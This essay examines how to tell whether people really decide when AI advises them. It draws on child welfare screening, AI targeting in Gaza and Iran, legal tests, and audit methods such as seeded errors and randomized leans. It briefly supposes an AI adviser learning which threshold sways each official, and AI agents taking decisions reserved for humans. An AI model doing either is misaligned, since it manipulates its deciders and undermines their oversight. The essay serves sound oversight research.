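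*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can make a majority vote wrong. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. The director should therefore pay more attention to the answers that differ than to how many models agree. She would still have to check those answers, and a human screener who knows the families might be a better second adviser than another model.

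### A coarser signal

Giving people less information can improve their decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, had 150 loan specialists decide which applications to approve. Some saw an AI score for each applicant, while others saw only whether the score was above or below a cutoff. With the cutoff at 50%, these specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the full score. They were also 6 points more accurate than those without AI.

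The coarse signal works by changing what people do in borderline cases. Suppose a specialist gives the AI score too little weight. She refuses a loan with a 60% chance of repayment because she has doubts about the application, but she would approve one with a 90% chance. If the system shows her only that the chance is above 50%, she can't tell these loans apart and may approve both. In the experiment, this usually improved decisions because the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI score didn't already reflect.

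That makes coarsening an odd way to protect human choice, since it improves accuracy by bringing people closer to the AI verdict. What it can give back to the decider is the position of the line. The director wrote that she would accept nine needless investigations to find one child in danger. If p is the chance that a child is in danger, an investigation is worthwhile to her when

9p > 1 − p, or p > 10%.

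The 50% line suited the loan experiment because Dreyfuss and Hoong paid the same bonus for a correct approval as for a correct refusal. Using it in child welfare would mean counting missing a child in danger and investigating needlessly as equally bad. A director who let her system's developer choose the line would hand over the main value judgment in her decision. Her 10% line might flag more calls than her staff can investigate, but she would then at least know how far her budget falls short of her aims.

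The director would also lose information about how close each call came to the line, and the score would still predict another phone call rather than danger. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that whoever designs the signal shares the decider's aims. If the designer has other aims, coarsening could work like the prosecutor's test, which grouped innocent defendants with guilty ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a different line for each specialist would add 2.5 points of accuracy, but an adviser with its own aims could use the same data to learn which line would sway each official.

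### The decider's own question and options

The director could also write the question and the options herself and have the AI system log what its analysis leaves out. The brief addressed how to choose half the calls, but she might instead ask how to find more of the children in danger with the staff she has. Before opening the system, she could ask her screeners for ideas, and one of them might suggest using high scores only to add calls. The log would list the records the system did not use, the other outcomes it could have predicted, and the options it considered and dropped, so she could see some of the choices about categories and evidence.

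The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch proposed much of this for politicians and officials in June 2026. Helming and Marsh's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* follows an imaginary transport official preparing a brief on traffic congestion. Before using a chatbot, he lists the main interests and trade-offs from his department's existing material and sends the list to his manager. Later, he marks everything he added after using the chatbot. He also keeps a short record of what it contributed, what he accepted or doubted, and which other framings he considered. His manager checks this record and sends the work back if there is no sign of a real challenge. When she meets outside experts, she first asks for their own proposals, because showing them the shortlist would direct the conversation toward it.

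Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure in a controlled experiment. The closest evidence comes from *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), in which 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Examining a plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance more than the other methods tested, without adding mental effort. Participants thought a "what if" exercise was more helpful, so their preferences did not show which method worked best.

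A log can't include an option that never came up in the system's analysis, and it comes from the adviser whose choices it is supposed to expose. The director could partly make up for this by running the analysis twice, with and without her list of options, and comparing the results. All this takes staff time. Helming and Marsh want organizations to set that time aside even under pressure, but they would not require the full procedure for every prompt or for work such as copying figures into a table.

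Intelligence officials may find these methods harder to apply. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes platforms that let policymakers query intelligence directly, so that intelligence becomes "the environment in which they decide." An official who consults such a platform all day has no clear point at which to write down a view before seeing the advice, and a rival has no single brief to challenge. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* calls for modernized analytic methods to handle this on-demand access.

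In the 2026 essay on judgment under tempo, Edmondson wants analysts to state which posture they have chosen and to account for the selection effects built into digital platforms. An official's screen could, for example, label advice as either a quick synthesis or a judgment that analysts have tested, and list the sources the platform ranked too low to show.

### Several visible frames

A fair objection to all these designs is that they only replace one frame with another. Someone has to choose which evidence goes on the page, which question is debated, or where to draw the line for a coarse signal. Even the director's own criteria will affect what she notices in the brief. An adviser who promised her a neutral presentation would therefore be misleading her.

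A person advised by an AI can still ask for more than one frame. In Helming and Marsh's example, an official asks a chatbot for the best way to reduce congestion, and it recommends charging drivers. When he asks for a way that limits costs for low-income commuters, it recommends more public transit. Both answers are defensible, and by comparing them he can see that the recommendation depends on whose interests count most. A single answer that blended the two might have hidden this.

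The director could ask for three rankings of her options: by how many children in danger each would miss, by how many families each would investigate needlessly, and by how much good the investigations would do. If the same option came first in all three, the choice of frame would matter little. But if automatic closure came first only in the ranking by needless investigations, she would know that approving it meant giving more weight to avoiding those investigations than to the other two measures.

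A biased adviser could choose three frames that all favor the same option, so at least one should come from a person with a different interest, such as a screener or a lawyer who represents families. Helming and Marsh also suggest a swap test, in which the user repeats a prompt with a different stated concern or audience and checks whether the recommendation changes. The director can do this in a few minutes without understanding the model. She can reasonably stop when new frames no longer change the recommendation, though she will often have to stop sooner because of a deadline.

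## How to tell a real approval from a formal one

The child-welfare director could compare three rankings of her options and still sign whatever her AI system preferred. Her signature would look the same whether or not she really made the decision, so anyone who wants to know needs other evidence. Armed forces that use AI to help choose targets say people make the decisions, but they have published very little such evidence.

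### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The account came from six intelligence officers who had served in the war, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, that its list at one point held as many as 37,000 people, and that the military knew it was only 90% accurate (Fortune, 2024). One officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to check that the person was male (Longreads, 2024).

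If these figures are right, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. Checking only that each person is male would catch any women among them but not, for example, a male civil defense worker. At that speed, one officer working 40 hours a week could approve the whole list in about five weeks. Apart from the check of each person's sex, the approvals would depend on the software.

The Israeli military, the IDF, denied this account. It said the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed targets. It also said that its directives require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and the expected collateral damage.

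Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly consistent. The habits the officers described could have existed alongside the rules the IDF described, since people can ignore a rule for months while it remains in force. The IDF's statement would have been a much stronger answer if it had included the typical time per approval and the share of marked people whom analysts rejected.

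The evidence against the IDF is thin too. Fortune could not verify the unnamed sources. The 20-second figure came from one officer, although +972 Magazine's later article *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* attributes it to "intelligence officers." RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

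### Maven and the war with Iran

The main American system is Maven, which Palantir now supplies as the Maven Smart System. It lets military personnel plan strikes in a single program and cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 people were using it by September 2026. NATO acquired a version in 2025, and both sides in Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

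Maven can affect a decision just by detecting something. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the raid, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The commander decided to attack, but he faced that decision only because Maven had detected the vehicle. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

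The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. This pace alone doesn't show that anyone rushed the approvals. One officer working around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each of the first 1,000 targets, but ten working in parallel could have spent 14 minutes on each. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

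Accounts of what the AI contributed also differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both outlets could be describing the same output, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer decides to strike it.

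An officer can also examine every target on a list carefully without ever considering whether more strikes lead to victory. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that these systems are mainly there to generate as many valuable targets as possible and don't address that question.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war on Iran, an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. The strike killed more than 170 people, most of them children, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A UN mission counted 157 deaths.

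The site had once been military. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which relays an American news report, says Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. Commercial satellite photographs from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

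Semafor's sources may be right that people, not AI, made the mistake, but the approval would have failed under either explanation. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. They would have seen much the same file if the building had still been part of a base, so their decision could not depend on whether it was, which was the most important fact. Studying the file carefully for an hour instead of 20 seconds would probably not have changed their decision.

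The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An automatic check on the age of photographs is a sensible response to this error, but reviewers will rely on that check too, so someone should measure how often it misses an old photograph.

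### What "final decisions" leaves open

During the war, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." An officer could keep this promise by approving 50 targets with one click or by spending a day on each. Cooper did not explain what the human has to examine, whether one approval can cover many targets, or who has to look for a reason to say no. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

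The Pentagon's best-known policy in this area, Directive 3000.09, doesn't settle these questions either. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define "appropriate." It mainly covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, so a system that recommends targets to an officer largely falls outside it. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

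An investigator may not even be able to establish that AI was involved. According to Tech Policy Press, the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. Testing whether an approval was real therefore requires a record of what the system proposed and what the approver saw and did.

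### What the law asks

Courts were dealing with a version of this problem long before AI. In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for agents who traded livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that if this was true, they had not received the hearing the law required. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." The Court allowed subordinates to collect and analyze the evidence, but the official had to consider it himself.

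To apply this test, a court needs to know what the official considered, and the Supreme Court soon made that hard to find out. By the time the case returned in 1938, the secretary had testified that he read parts of the bulky record, read the agents' briefs at home, made a few changes to findings his staff had drafted, and signed them. The Court said it was not its function to probe his mental processes. In 1941, in a later round of the case, it added that nobody should have questioned him about them. Judges have since made exceptions, mainly when there are strong signs of bad faith.

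If this rule applied to the director's decision, a log could show which parts of the brief she opened, but not whether she thought about them. The Court's 1938 ruling suggests another kind of evidence. The Court struck down the fees because the agents had not had a fair chance to see and answer the government's case before the secretary signed. If families' lawyers could read the AI brief before the director approved it, they would have a reason to look for the fourth option, and the director would have to respond to a real objection.

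In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union looked at how the decision was made in practice instead of at what the official read. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. This reasoning comes close to making real authority the test, and it makes the adviser answerable. Without such a rule, as Zheng and colleagues warn, the human approver may take the blame for outcomes they could not meaningfully control.

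A high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the lender relied on the score, because a careful lender would also refuse most people who are unlikely to repay. Suppose a score of 60 separates applicants labelled "good" from those labelled "poor". Applicants who score 59 and 61 should be almost equally likely to repay, so if the lender accepts 12% of the first group and 88% of the second, the label probably decided most of these cases. If the rates are 48% and 52%, the lender is probably using other information. An auditor could make this comparison from existing records.

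In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this rule must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated assessment of personal characteristics. The act lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. To show meaningful involvement, an organization would need evidence that its reviewers had the information, time and power to reach a different result, and preferably examples of them doing so for good reasons.

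Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mostly about design. Developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop them. The EU has postponed these duties by amendment to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as credit and employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A developer can show that the override button works and that the training covers automation bias without showing that overseers will press the button when they should. The estate agents' denial that the asking price had influenced them suggests that people are poor judges of their own bias. A regulator would also need results from tests with real overseers.

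When an AI system identifies people by their faces, the act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border cases. If each of them independently catches 30% of false matches, together they catch 51% (1 − 0.7²). If they make the same mistakes because they see the same blurred photograph, the second person adds little. The act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to a targeting system like Maven.

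### Time and override rates

The most direct way to judge approvals is to see how the decisions turned out, which works for loans but not for every decision. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, point out that if leaders start a war on an AI system's advice, nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. In such cases, the evidence has to come from the approval itself.

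Time per approval is easy to record, but it can only rule out a real approval, not confirm one. A six-page brief of about 3,000 words takes roughly twelve minutes to read, so a director who signs after 40 seconds has not read it. A director who signs after an hour may have been doing something else, or may have carefully studied outdated evidence. Variation in time across proposals is more informative, because a reviewer who spends the same 90 seconds on simple and difficult proposals is probably not responding to their content.

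The override rate, the share of proposals that people reject or change, has a different flaw, which is that it doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are seriously flawed. One reviewer rejects 18 of the flawed proposals and two sound ones. Another rejects 20 at random, which on average include fewer than one of the flawed ones. Both have an override rate of 2%. If a regulator demanded a rate of at least 5%, the second reviewer could comply by rejecting 30 more proposals at random, while the first would have to reject at least 28 more sound ones.

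The override rate also falls when the adviser improves. If a new version of the system made only two serious errors in 1,000 proposals, a reviewer who caught both would override 0.2% of the proposals, and an outsider might conclude that she had stopped paying attention.

### Seeded errors

An auditor can solve part of this problem by adding proposals whose flaws she already knows. Suppose that over a year she mixes 40 flawed proposals into the real ones, and reviewers stop 12. Their detection rate is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. With so few cases, luck matters, so she should also report a 95% interval, a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a rate p among n cases, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) is

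[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.3 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 18% to 45%. If the real proposals include 20 serious flaws and reviewers catch them at the same rate, between 11 and 16 will get through.

The width of the interval limits what the agency can learn. If reviewers stop 18 of 40 the next year, chance could easily explain the increase from 30% to 45%, so the agency could not yet claim that detection had improved. The auditor would need about 320 seeded flaws to estimate the rate to within five percentage points.

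She also has to count the sound proposals the reviewers stop. A reviewer who rejects 30% of all proposals at random will also stop about 12 of the 40 flawed ones. If reviewers stop 30% of the flawed proposals but only 3% of the sound ones, they are telling the two apart, though not very well.

The choice of flaws matters as much as the number. Reviewers will probably notice a risk score of 140%, but not a model that predicts new reports given how screeners handled past calls. The auditor should therefore seed the kinds of flaw that have caused harm, such as a missing option or an old photograph. Reviewers without access to newer photographs would miss the old one however hard they tried. The rate measures the whole arrangement, including what reviewers can see, so a low rate is not necessarily their fault.

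Standard tests of AI models don't supply this information. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that these tests reveal little about how people use a system under time pressure and in a chain of command, or how much they grow to over-rely on it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) notes that two American industries already use seeded tests. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays and records how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must analyze samples whose true results are known to an outside body but not to the laboratory.

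Airport tests can make screeners look better than they are. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Seeding makes flaws more common, so it helps keep reviewers alert while it continues, but the measured rate will not apply after it stops. A projected image also tests only whether the screener sees a weapon on the display. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover government testers had carried mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

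Laboratories usually know which samples are tests. In a 1985 study, *Crisis in Drug Testing*, researchers disguised test samples as ordinary patients' urine and sent them to 13 laboratories. Some laboratories missed every sample that contained cocaine. The researchers concluded that laboratories take more care with samples they know are tests. The official tests are also small. A round typically has five samples, and a laboratory needs four correct answers to pass. A laboratory that is right only 60% of the time would pass about a third of rounds.

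An agency could reduce these problems by disguising the seeded proposals well, spreading them over the year and having an outsider write them. It should also keep testing experienced reviewers. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people who came to rely on direct answers from an AI system became worse at detecting even obvious errors, so a good score in the first month may not last.

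If reviewers approve a seeded proposal, somebody has to stop it before it takes effect. The child-welfare agency can hold approved proposals for an hour while the auditor removes the ones she seeded. In a war, a mistake in removing them could kill people, so armed forces should run such tests only in exercises, even though officers may behave differently there.

### Randomized leans as an audit

A reviewer could catch every seeded error and still choose whichever option the adviser favors in every close decision. An auditor can measure this deference with the coin-flip method from the Greenfields trial.

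Suppose 50 counties consult the same AI system about screening hotline calls. Independent experts first confirm that two of the options are reasonable. An auditor then has the system write two honest briefs, one favoring each option, and randomly assigns one to each county's director. If 20 of the 25 directors whose brief favors the first option choose it, and six of the other 25 do, then changing which option the brief favors raised the share choosing the first option from 24% to 80%, or 56 percentage points. The 95% interval is roughly 33 to 79 points. Even at the low end, the system's preference would have determined about a third of the decisions.

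The same audit could not show that the system had no influence. The auditor would need nearly 800 decisions to reliably detect a shift of ten points. The method is therefore best at detecting heavy influence, which is also the kind that matters most.

The two tests measure different things, as some invented figures show:

| Approver | Flawed proposals stopped | Sound proposals stopped | Shift caused by the lean |
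|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each case | 80% | 3% | 10 points |
| Signs everything | 0% | 0% | 100 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Catches errors but follows leans | 80% | 3% | 70 points |

The approver who tosses a coin looks perfectly independent in the last column, and only her rejections of sound proposals show that she is deciding at random. The approvers in the top and bottom rows look equally good until someone varies which way the framing leans.

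People may object if their employer secretly varies the advice they receive. An agency could tell its directors in advance that some briefs will vary and get their general consent, then explain each test afterward. It should also restrict the test to decisions where both options are acceptable, since families will live with the results. This rules out many decisions people care about most, but the agency could use past cases or realistic exercises for those.

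### What AI companies could disclose

AI companies face the same problem themselves as AI agents begin to propose decisions about how to develop and deploy other AI systems. In November 2026 the safety research organization Apollo Research published a proposal by Pistillo and colleagues for what these companies should disclose. For authorization, each company would list the consequential decisions it reserves for people, such as whether to start a large training run, deploy a model internally or shut down AI agents. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval of certain decisions but has not yet said which.

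Companies would also disclose how they make sure that the people approving these decisions judge for themselves. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring such independence by the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that approvers override. Companies would also report any case in which an AI agent made a decision reserved for humans.

This would tell outsiders more than a promise that a human signs off. But a company may make only a dozen such decisions a year. If it added 40 flawed proposals, its executives would spend most of their time reviewing fakes, and if it added only three, the result would be almost meaningless. The company would probably have to use practice cases, and executives may be more suspicious of those than of a real proposal with a launch date. A company that wrote its own flaws could also make them easy to spot, so ideally outsiders would write them. The company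 should publish the figure with the number of cases, the share of sound proposals that the same people rejected, and examples of the flaws.

The override rate also doesn't quite fit the evidence Pistillo and colleagues cite for it. It measures how often people reject flawed proposals, but the coin-flip trial tested the effect of leaning advice toward one option. Whether a new model is safe enough to deploy is often a close call, so executives could stop 36 of 40 flawed proposals and still deploy whenever the agent favored it. A company could check for this by giving its executives briefs on past deployment decisions, using a coin flip to decide which way each brief leans, and publishing how much the lean changed their answers.
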